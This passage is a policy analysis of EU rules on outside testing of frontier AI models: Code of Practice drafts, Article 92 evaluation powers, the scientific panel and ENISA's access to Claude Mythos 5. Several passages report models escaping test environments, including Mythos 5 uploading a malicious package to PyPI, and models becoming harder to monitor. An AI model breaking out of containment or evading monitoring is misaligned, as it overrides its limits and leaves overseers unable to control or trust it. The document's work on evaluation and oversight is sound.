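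The lobbyists had a stronger case against a different indicator. For the most serious risks, it set a target of spending 75% as many engineering hours on elicitation as on the company's largest project outside safety. If that project took 40,000 hours, elicitation would need 30,000. The lobbyists said this would lock in current methods and discourage automation. They had a point, because a company that automated half of its testing could miss the target simply because it needed fewer engineering hours.

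### March 2025: 20 business days, and no promise of independent reporting

The chairs received 354 responses on the first draft and 336 on the December text. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all the performance indicators, several of which the chairs considered inflexible or easy to game. It also dropped the 30-day deadline for admitting evaluators, which no later version restored.

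The new text also dropped "non-restrictive" access. The chairs explained that API access would be enough, and that companies could set stricter criteria for sensitive versions such as base models. In return, the text promised evaluators free API credits for non-commercial research on systemic risks and access to versions without certain safeguards, and it cut the maximum publication delay from 60 days to 30.

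For testing before release, the chairs replaced a general promise of access with a list:

- fine-tuning and logits
- high rate limits
- inputs and outputs, including chains of thought
- the model without its safeguards
- extra abilities for the model, such as running scripts or operating a browser
- grey-box and white-box access, where a case-by-case assessment showed that it was necessary

The list came with a limit. Signatories would give only "the lowest level of access sufficient for rigorous model evaluations".

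The figure of 20 business days also first appeared here. A period of at least that length "could, e.g., indicate" that evaluators had enough time for most risks and methods. The final text is a little firmer, giving the same period as an example of what is appropriate.

The March text also tied testing time to how stable the model was and how closely it matched the version the company would release. A model counted as stable once its core functions, such as tool calling, stopped changing and its benchmark scores no longer changed significantly between snapshots. The final text drops this provision. METR could have used it to ask for more time with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose supposedly final version may have had a bug.

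The deletion that hurt evaluators most concerned publication. The March version of the measure on testing before release dropped the promise that evaluators could report independently and the promise not to retaliate. The chairs explained several other changes to this measure but not this deletion.

The chairs did explain a related change. Some stakeholders worried about having to work with evaluators who wouldn't respect trade secrets, so the chairs clarified that a company could turn such evaluators away, even if this left it with no qualified evaluator. This helps interpret the final exemption for companies that fail to appoint anyone. The chairs seem to have counted a disagreement about confidentiality as a failed search, but their explanation doesn't extend this to a company that offers too few days for testing.

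The March draft largely removed a company's option to skip outside testing by comparing its model with a rival's. To rely on a comparison with any model, a company would need enough insight into that model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The chairs assumed companies had this insight into their own models and fully open-source ones, so a competitor's closed model would rarely qualify. They also added a separate exemption for "safely derived" models. The commitment to outside testing before release would have started only on 2 November 2025, because stakeholders still thought there were too few evaluators.

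### Whether outside testing should be optional

Industry bodies still objected. *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that some called the external risk assessments "burdensome".

The second lobby paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argues more fully that outside assessment should be optional, both before and after release. The lobbyists pointed out that the AI Act requires providers to assess risks without prescribing a method, and that Recital 114 allows internal or external testing. They added that the science of evaluation was young, few experts could assess these risks from outside, and criteria for judging the validity of external tests were still being developed, so compulsory outside tests would use up limited resources without clear benefits. They also wanted a more flexible approach in place of the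 emphasis on grey-box and white-box access.

They accepted that the Code could encourage outside testing before release, but only when the model added risk, the company lacked the expertise to assess that risk, and the company could find a qualified assessor. The December draft had required a test if either the model added risk or the company lacked expertise. The difference is large because the biggest developers employ some of the best testers. OpenAI has its own hacking experts, so under this proposal the Code wouldn't even have encouraged it to bring in Irregular.

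The Partnership on AI, by contrast, argued that independent assessment brings in the broad expertise the work needs and builds trust that the results are objective. In March, the chairs proposed a recital in which signatories would have recognised that outside assessors can add expertise and independent assurance even when a model poses no additional risk. The think tank interface wanted outside assessment by default, and Tlaie and Farrell argued for access deeper than black-box. The lobbyists' three conditions took no account of independence, which a company can't supply itself, however good its staff.

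The providers' strongest argument is legal. "As appropriate" in Recital 114 could mean that providers decide when outside assessment is appropriate, or that it depends on the circumstances. The chairs preferred the second reading, and said that specifying when outside assessment was appropriate fitted their interpretation of the recital. A court might well side with the providers on what the Act alone requires, but signing the Code is voluntary.

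The practical arguments are weaker. Doubts about whether external tests are valid also apply to the company's own tests, which often use the same methods. A shortage of evaluators justifies excusing a company that can't find one, as every version since December has done, but not a company that can. The shortage also depends partly on the rules, since fewer people will start a testing organisation if hiring one is optional.

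### What the final text kept

| Term | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that need outside testing before release | Those where the model may add risk or the company lacks expertise | All systemic risks, with exemptions, from 2 November 2025 | All systemic risks, with exemptions |
| Search for an evaluator | Early search in good faith | Public call of at least two weeks, for example | Public call of 20 business days, for example |
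| Testing time | "Enough" | At least 20 business days as a possible sign of enough | At least 20 business days as an example |
| Reporting on tests before release | Ability to report independently | No such promise in the measure on these tests | Evaluator keeps control of publication, but its contract can restrict it |
| Access after release | "Non-restrictive", within 30 days of a request | API access with free credits | Free access to several versions |
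| Longest normal delay to publication after release | 60 days | 30 days | 30 business days |

The experts rejected the proposal to make outside testing optional. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gasiola, 2025) singled out the commitment to allow external evaluators as controversial. The experts also kept harmful manipulation on the list of risks that every signatory has to assess. The lobbyists had wanted to remove it because they thought the risk depended mostly on the products that companies build from a model. Evaluators who test a model before release still receive compute and engineering support.

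The providers got most of what they wanted on the choice of evaluators. They select the evaluators and can require them to protect commercial secrets, which is close to the practice the lobbyists described.

The final Code also loosened the test for similarly safe models. Under the March draft, all of the new model's scores had to be equal to or lower than its predecessor's, and it couldn't have any additional modalities, capabilities or affordances. A model that scored 71% where its predecessor scored 70%, or that had learned to operate a browser, would have failed. Under the final text, either change would be acceptable as long as it didn't materially increase the risk.

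The terms on depth of access, by contrast, became more demanding. The final Code omits the labels "grey-box" and "white-box", as lobbyists may have wanted, but it lists activations and gradients and drops the instruction to give the lowest sufficient level of access.

In the terms for access after release, evaluators gained a clear promise of access to chains of thought, but signatories gained an exemption for similarly safe models and permission to analyse the tests for safety purposes. The March draft would have required the evaluator's express consent for that analysis. The wait before publication also grew from 30 days to 30 business days, so an evaluator who reported a finding on 7 September 2026 could publish it on 19 October instead of 7 October. Under the December indicator, it would have waited until 6 November.

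The December draft's protection against "financial" consequences never returned. The March draft contained a full commitment not to retaliate against "any worker" who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks. The July version weakened this commitment to an example of a healthy risk culture, but broadened it to cover "any person" and to include publication.

The experts also dropped the November 2025 start date for outside testing. But according to Gil Gasiola, the Commission informally recognised a general one-year grace period in which the AI Office would assume good faith and help signatories reach full compliance, without treating them as having broken their commitments. If that year began with the Act's duties in August 2025, it covered AISI's five business days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but probably not Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September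 2026.

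## The Commission's own evaluations and its power to demand access

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and demand the access it needs. AI companies helped to shape the Code and could decline to sign it, but they can't opt out of Article 92. Meta, which refused to sign, would have to comply with a request just as OpenAI would. The power belongs to the Commission, so ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, couldn't have used it to get access to Claude Mythos 5.

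By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92. It had adopted detailed rules for such evaluations and sent companies several rounds of questions, including some about the access that external evaluators receive.

### When the Commission can evaluate a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives the current text, under which the AI Office can evaluate a model on either of two grounds:

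- **Compliance:** the AI Office wants to know whether a provider is meeting its obligations, and the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. This ground covers every general-purpose model.
- **Systemic risk:** the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. This ground covers only systemic-risk models.

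A company can put off a compliance evaluation by answering the Commission's questions fully, because the AI Office must first find the information insufficient. Evaluations of systemic risk have no such condition, and the words "in particular" mean that the AI Office doesn't have to wait for an alert before starting one. A company that has answered every question may therefore still have to give the Commission access to its model.

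On either ground, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, but it doesn't need the Board's consent. According to Uuk, the Board met on 18 November and expects to meet next in early March. An urgent case would probably need a consultation between meetings, which Article 92 doesn't seem to prevent.

A request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline for providing access, and the fines for failing to do so. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards, but the company can't insist on one to delay the request.

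Under Article 92, the Commission can request access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code alone would reveal little about what a language model can do, because that depends mostly on the parameters (weights) learned in training. Article 92 doesn't mention parameters, but the Commission's more detailed rules do.

### How deep the access can go

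Those rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August. Article 2 requires the Commission to specify, in a formal decision, the technical means, tools, components and conditions of the access it wants, along with a deadline. The decision can also set minimum standards for performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much work it can do in a given time).

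The access may include:

- an API, or access from inside the company
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model
- every level of access that the company's own employees have

This goes further than the Code's list for evaluation teams. An evaluator with the weights can fine-tune the model, compute gradients and read activations without asking the company each time. The comparison with employees may be more useful in practice, because the Commission doesn't need to know in advance which tools a company has built. If the internal testers have a helpful-only version and software that helps the model plan attacks, the Commission can ask for both.

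The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Under the regulation, the Commission makes the first judgement about what that means, whereas under the Code, which also uses the word "appropriate", the company does. A company that disagrees with the Commission would have to challenge the decision in the EU courts, and the decision would normally stay in force in the meantime. The company must also ensure that no technical or other constraint, such as a usage limit too low for a long hacking test, materially impedes an appropriate evaluation.

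Article 92 seems to cover model weights already, because "further appropriate technical means" is open-ended and source code is only one example. A company's argument that an implementing regulation can only set out arrangements for that power, and can't add weights to it, therefore seems weak. The company would have a stronger objection if a particular test didn't need the weights. If the Commission only wants to know how often a model helps with a dangerous biology question, a helpful-only version behind an API would probably be enough, and copying the weights to another site would create a risk of theft for little gain.

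The Commission may require the company to disable logging that could record its access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. The regulation has no equivalent of the Code's exception for evaluators who permit logging, because the Commission is itself the evaluator and decides whether to have it disabled. Disabling logs keeps test questions away from a company that might train on them, but it may also switch off a system that would detect an agent leaving the test environment. This kind of escape happened in AISI's tests in July 2026, and AISI's own monitoring caught it. If the Commission wants to test hacking without the company's logs, it needs equally good monitoring of its own.

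### Deadlines for access and the length of a test

The company must provide access without undue delay and within the time limit in the Commission's decision. That period starts on the working day after the event that triggers it. The regulation doesn't set a number of days. A company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission considers whether the reasons are well supported and whether an extension would harm the investigation.

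The evaluation also has no minimum or maximum length. The Code's example of 20 business days doesn't apply, and Article 92 doesn't tie the test to a release date. An expert working for the Commission could therefore spend three months on a model, as long as the access remained appropriate to the purpose. The main drawback is that the model may be on sale throughout.

### What changed from the consultation draft

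The Commission consulted on a draft of the regulation before adopting it. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and everything available to employees. The adopted regulation kept all of this, and the identifiable changes are smaller.

| Subject | Draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | API, internal access, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure, system state, employees' levels of access | The same list |
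| Records of the Commission's access | Company may have to "disable and remove" logging | Company may have to disable logging |
| Speed | Access in a timely and effective manner | Access without undue delay and within the time limit |
| Time to answer preliminary findings before a fine | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

The regulation gives companies a week longer than the draft did to defend themselves, and perhaps lets them keep logging software installed as long as it is off. It also keeps the Commission's power to order urgent interim measures. Under Article 5, the Commission can do this before opening formal proceedings, and can stop a company from making a model available on the market. There must be a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the company has infringed the Act, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public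 interest.

### Choosing the experts

When the Commission wants independent experts to run an evaluation, it normally publishes a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria, and it can keep a standing list of suitable applicants. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedures. Only direct appointment and choosing from an existing list are likely to be fast.

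When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, Article 3 of the regulation requires it to consider:

- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources
- earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission
- contracts with the company under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months

These are factors to weigh and don't automatically disqualify anyone, but they apply most strongly to the most experienced people. The panel includes Hjalmar Wijk, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research. METR tests OpenAI's models under non-disclosure agreements, and Apollo signed a new agreement with OpenAI in November 2026. Both men could say that they sit on the panel in a personal capacity and that the contracts belong to their employers, but the reference to shared personnel and resources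 makes that answer less convincing.

Applying the factors strictly would lead the Commission to favour academics, who may never have tested an unreleased frontier model, but if it applied them loosely, a company could argue that a rival's contractor was inspecting its secrets. A mixed team seems the most sensible compromise, with the evaluators listing their contracts in the declarations of interest that every appointed expert has to make.

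A company can submit "reasoned observations" about an expert's independence or competence, but it has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, if the expert's circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. The provision about observations cites paragraph 4 instead of paragraph 5, which is probably a drafting error and unlikely to matter.

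Experts must have adequate information security before the Commission appoints them and maintain it throughout their appointment. They must also maintain the "availability to the Commission" of sensitive information they receive, so an expert can't withhold the evidence and hand over only a conclusion.

### Whether anyone can publish the results

The regulation gives experts no right to publish. It binds them to the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act and Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The treaty article forbids them to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, particularly information about companies, even after their duties end.

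These rules protect confidential information but don't expressly prohibit experts from writing about methods or general lessons. However, the experts work on the Commission's behalf, and a named model's test score could well count as confidential business information, so in practice they would need the Commission's agreement to publish anything about a particular model. By contrast, an evaluator under Measure 3.5 of the Code can normally publish after 30 business days even if the company objects.

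Article 78 also binds the Commission, which must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as investigations and public security. The Commission may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it, and must delete it when it is no longer needed. These last three duties also apply to the experts.

Article 78 doesn't affect the Commission's right to exchange information and issue warnings, so it could announce that a model gives dangerous help with cyber-attacks without revealing the test tasks or how the model works. It can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a suitable confidentiality arrangement. That might let it compare results with AISI, although AISI is a testing institute without a regulator's powers and Article 78 doesn't oblige the Commission to share anything.

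If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, Article 9 of the regulation gives it a clearer procedure for disclosure. The Commission can require the company to mark what it considers confidential and justify each claim. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose information the company calls confidential if the claim is wrong or there is an "overriding interest" in disclosure. The company has a week to object. If it does, the Commission can adopt a reasoned decision to disclose, which can take effect no sooner than a week after notification.

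The proceedings could also expose the evaluators' secrets. The company receives every document that the preliminary findings mention, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file. If the file contained the evaluation questions, those advisers might be able to read them, though they must not pass them on. The Commission can withhold its internal documents, but the regulation doesn't specify whether an appointed expert's test set counts as an internal document. An expert with valuable questions may want to settle this before starting.

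### The scientific panel and its alerts

The scientific panel has 60 members, appointed in June 2026 for renewable 24-month terms. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, they advise on evaluation methods and on which models carry systemic risk, and support enforcement of the Act. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës the vice-chair.

Under Article 90 the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert must name a contact at the company and set out the facts and reasons. The Commission may then use its powers after informing the Board, but it isn't required to act on the alert.

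An alert matters mainly because it helps the AI Office justify an evaluation. A reasoned warning from 60 outside scientists would make it much harder for a company to claim in court that the Commission had no good reason to demand its weights. Ignoring such a warning would also embarrass the Commission.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its full powers began. The panel's members did not take up their posts until June 2026, so the alerts could have covered at most the last two months of that period.

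The panel can also ask the Commission to request information it needs for its work from a company. After a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result (European Commission).

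At its regular meeting on 23 November, the panel discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations, alongside cyber risk, harmful manipulation, chemical and biological threats, and loss of control. The Commission's account mentions no alert, no evaluation method and no recommendation on access or testing time. AI Office staff presented their enforcement work and asked members for topics, so the meeting seems to have been mostly about planning.

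The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who sits on the panel, as lead scientific adviser. His role includes model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### The August 2026 requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents it must keep under the Act and any other information needed to assess compliance. The first requests probably went out on 24 August rather than 29 August, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described them on 26 August.

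Reports also differ on which companies received which requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies had received requests about safety, security and the training of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright and had sent the safety questions to some developers of the "most advanced" models. She said some others didn't get the safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

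The two accounts are compatible if the spokesman was describing all the requests together. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) supports this reading, reporting that the requests went to more than 30 recipients in total and covered two subjects. Virkkunen's version is also more plausible because far fewer than 30 companies have a systemic-risk model.

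Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission was interested in how much access developers give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. In its safety questions, the Commission also asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model.

It is less clear how binding the requests were. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". When the AI Office supervises finished AI systems, a simple request creates no duty to reply, though a misleading reply can lead to a fine (Mondaq). But requests to model providers rest on Article 91, which requires an answer, and Article 101 provides for fines if a company doesn't give one. According to Euractiv, the Commission sends a second request before it fines anyone. A company that ignored the August letter would probably have had a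 second chance, but it would have been unwise to rely on it.

The companies replied, and the AI Office was still analysing their answers in early November, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The answers aren't public, but they could give the AI Office the first comparison of evaluators' access across companies that doesn't depend on voluntary surveys.

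In Lisbon, Virkkunen also described the use of outside experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. The Commission had already hinted at this reading of Article 55 on the web page for its July workshop. If this reading is right, Meta must bring in external evaluators too. Virkkunen's remark to four journalists doesn't settle the law, but companies now know how the Commission interprets it.

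### From questions to possible proceedings

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall them (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission was also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026, citing Heise). An Article 92 evaluation that involves weights would need a similar environment.

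The Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents in October and sent them further questions on 6 November. Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The November questions also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk). The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

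On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not formally opened an investigation by then, although some outlets described its October questions as one.

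The Commission can evaluate a model before it opens proceedings, and can open proceedings without an evaluation. Three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have urged EU leaders in an open letter to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the strictest obligations depend on companies' own declarations, which the EU needs the capacity to check (Uuk).

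Article 92 may be of limited use as a substitute for testing before release, because the AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official said that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

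Companies could dispute even that limited claim, since an escape isn't obviously the same as placing a model on the market. The Commission's best reply is that Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. But if the Commission accepts the official's position, it probably can't demand access to an unreleased model that hasn't escaped. Its power to stop a model from becoming "available on the market" doesn't clearly change this, because in EU product law that phrase can include further supply of a product already on sale.

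### A request to a company that gave its testers three days

Suppose a company releases a flagship model on Monday 11 January 2027. Its external cybersecurity testers had three days with only the released version, which solved 22 of 100 hacking tasks and refused most of the others. The company's own team had eight weeks with a helpful-only version, which solved 70.

The AI Office could learn of the difference from the Model Report if the company has signed the Code, or by requesting the information under Article 91 if it hasn't. Allowing three days of testing may breach the Code if the company is a signatory, but a non-signatory has made no commitment to allow 20 days.

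The AI Office would therefore do better to focus on the model. The outside test can't confirm the company's figure of 70, since most of the tasks ended in refusals, and the company's report doesn't show whether better elicitation would have produced 90. These gaps are a good reason to find the information insufficient for a compliance evaluation. The Office could also rely on the systemic-risk ground, which would save at least the two weeks spent waiting for answers.

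Even with an Article 91 request, a fast schedule might look like this:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Company releases the model |
| 12 January | AI Office sends questions and allows ten working days |
| 26 January | Company answers |
| 1 February | After consulting the Board, the Commission adopts a decision requesting access within ten working days |
| 15 February | Deadline for access |
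| 16 February–15 March | Experts test for 20 working days |

The experts would finish nine weeks after the release. That is optimistic, because the AI Office sent its questions in August 2026 and was still analysing the replies 11 weeks later.

The decision could request the released version, the helpful-only version, their chains of thought and the scaffolding that the company's team used. It should also set a minimum throughput. Ten six-hour attempts at each of the 100 tasks, on both versions, would take 20 days of continuous running even with 25 attempts in parallel. If the decision set no minimum, the company could meet the deadline by providing an account that allows only five attempts in parallel.

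The company would probably object. It could say that a helpful-only version is too dangerous to share. The Commission could offer to test it on the company's premises, but has little reason to give up the test, because the company's employees already use that version. The Commission's argument would be harder if no such version existed, because the regulation requires access to what a company has and doesn't clearly oblige it to train something new. The Commission could then request the weights or a fine-tuning interface and remove the refusals itself.

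The company could also object to an expert who tested a rival's model the previous summer. The Commission would have to take that contract into account, but the objection wouldn't by itself stop the evaluation. The company might also ask for two more weeks to set up secure accounts. It should get the extra time only if it can explain why ten working days aren't enough to provide access that its own staff have had for months.

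If a company refused access altogether, the Commission could start proceedings to fine it without first proving that the model was dangerous. The company would have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. A company that gave the experts only the released version of the model would be in a similar position, although it could argue that it had provided some access and that further access wasn't appropriate.

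Suppose instead that the company cooperates and the experts find that the helpful-only version solves 88 tasks. The Commission can ask whether the company's evaluation met the state of the art, and whether its safeguards are strong enough for a more capable model than it had reported. It can request mitigation measures under Article 93 if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It could also warn the public about the result without publishing the tasks. The external testers who had only three days would gain no right to more time with the next model, unless the company had signed the Code or agreed to more time in their contract.

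## The EU cybersecurity agency's wait for Claude Mythos 5

The European Commission spent about five months of 2026 trying to get ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. ENISA assesses cyber threats across the Union but has no power to demand a model from an AI company. The Commission has had that power under Article 92 since 2 August, when most of the wait was over. ENISA got access through negotiation in September.

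### April and May: meetings without access

Anthropic previewed Mythos in April. The model was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to vetted institutions, which were supposed to find and fix weaknesses before criminals could exploit them, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). In May, Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026) reported that most partners in the programme, called Project Glasswing, were American, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase.

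The UK's AISI was one of the few foreign bodies with access. It found that Mythos Preview, the April version, completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks over 70% of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). EU officials could therefore learn about the model's capabilities from the British test, but they couldn't run their own.

In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that by then the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic and was still not ready to discuss whether it would get Mythos. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, contrasted the two companies and said a similar offer would be the ideal outcome of the talks with Anthropic.

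The Commission may not have been ready to receive either model. Regnier avoided a question about whether it had requested Mythos. The Commission hadn't decided whether OpenAI's model should go to ENISA, the AI Office or another department, and Regnier gave no details of how it would keep the model secure. A company worried about leaks has some reason to wait until it knows who will use its model and how.

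Anthropic also turned down an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because of the short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Regnier then said the Commission would "ensure" it received access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

Commission officials planned to ask Anthropic for access to the model in person in San Francisco on 28 May (Bloomberg Government, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which would make it the first EU body with access (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

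### June to September: terms of access and American restrictions

At that point, ENISA had been offered access to the model but did not yet have it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Negotiates EU Access to Mythos* reports that the agency told the Financial Times the conditions were "still being agreed". The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

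It was unclear how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos (heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*). If ENISA used the model on Anthropic's servers to look for weaknesses in an EU institution's software, a foreign company could end up with a list of places to attack that institution. ENISA could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but then Anthropic would have to trust ENISA to protect the model's parameters.

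Reports differ on when the two sides settled these terms. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes an agreement in early June, while a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access. The two sides may have agreed in principle in June and argued about the details afterwards.

In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a less powerful model with stronger safeguards. Within days, the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic an export control directive (German Marshall Fund). Export controls restrict which foreigners can receive sensitive goods or technology.

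Accounts of what the government ordered also differ. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, reports that Anthropic had to take both Mythos and Fable 5 offline worldwide, and that the government cited a claimed jailbreak. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says Bloomberg described a block on releasing the latest models to any foreign national. Both could be right, since a company that can't check every user's nationality might have to switch a model off for everyone. Washington later eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain (Business Standard).

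It is hard to say how much of the delay Anthropic caused. Anthropic chose its first partners in April, and no report mentions an American restriction on ENISA before June. After that, the EU's own security arrangements, the negotiations with Anthropic and the US restrictions could all have held up access, and nobody has published a detailed timeline of the talks.

On 10 September, about 100 days after Anthropic's offer, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier, and the Commission said that ENISA would not get that version. Anthropic declined to comment, Techzine reports.

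The day before the confirmation, Anthropic published an assessment of how four of its models reached the open internet during misconfigured evaluations. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). ENISA therefore needed a test environment that could contain the model, regardless of what it had agreed about data.

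### What ENISA received

The Commission named the version and gave almost no other details. It did not say whether Anthropic had switched off any safeguards, where the model ran, how long ENISA could use it or what ENISA could publish.

The offer to join Project Glasswing suggests what kind of access ENISA got. Glasswing partners use Mythos to look for flaws in software, so the model must answer at least some requests that a public model would refuse. But an evaluator measuring the model's limits has different needs from these partners, and public accounts don't show that ENISA had high usage limits, visible chains of thought or a helpful-only version.

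ENISA probably can't rely on the Code to protect its tests and publications, because members of an invitation-only security programme aren't necessarily external evaluators under the Code. Any similar protection would have to be in ENISA's agreement with Anthropic.

ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI had released that model eight days earlier, while ENISA got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)).

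The difference in speed is striking, but the comparison isn't quite fair to Anthropic, because OpenAI was already selling Astra to customers and Anthropic never put Mythos 5 on general sale. If ENISA had only the customer version of Astra, OpenAI gave up very little by providing it quickly, and the safeguards would have limited any test of hacking ability. If ENISA had a version without those safeguards, OpenAI was much more forthcoming than Anthropic. It is unclear from public accounts which version ENISA had.

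| Tester and model | Access | Safeguards | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos Preview | By May 2026, while Anthropic still restricted the model to selected partners | Not stated | Over 70% success on expert-level tasks |
| ENISA, Mythos 5 | Confirmed 10 September, about three months after release to partners | Not disclosed | None reported |
| ENISA, GPT-6 Astra | Reported by 11 September, eight days after release | Not disclosed | None reported |
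| AISI, Mythos 5.1 | None at launch on 1 September | – | – |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Results in December | Cyber safeguards off | Paper and blog post |

### The legal basis

Neither Article 55 of the AI Act nor the Code entitles ENISA to a model, so its access must have had another basis.

The arrangement appears to have been negotiated. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", and AFP reported that Brussels had been negotiating access (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). Anthropic made its offer two months before the Commission could have enforced a request under Article 92.

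The prospect of the new powers in August may still have helped the agency get access. Regnier had publicly linked access to those powers, and the agreement came less than six weeks after they began. But by then Washington had also eased its restrictions and members of the European Parliament had intervened. According to The Next Web, the Commission hasn't said whether political pressure made a difference.

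The Next Web is too harsh on the Commission when it contrasts the five-month arrangement with a regulator "simply using powers already available to it", because the Commission didn't have those powers for most of the five months. Its detailed rules for requesting access took effect on 10 August. If it had consulted the AI Board in advance and adopted a decision that day with a deadline of ten working days, Anthropic would have had until 24 August. This would have saved just over two weeks at best, and Anthropic could have asked for an extension.

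A formal request might also have been difficult because the Act generally covers only models on the EU market. Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to American organisations, so it could argue that the model wasn't on the EU market and that the Commission had no power to demand it. For Mythos 5, that argument would depend on whether Anthropic had supplied the model to anyone in the EU. A company that keeps its most dangerous model out of Europe may therefore avoid European evaluation, even though hackers could use the model, or a stolen copy, to attack European targets.

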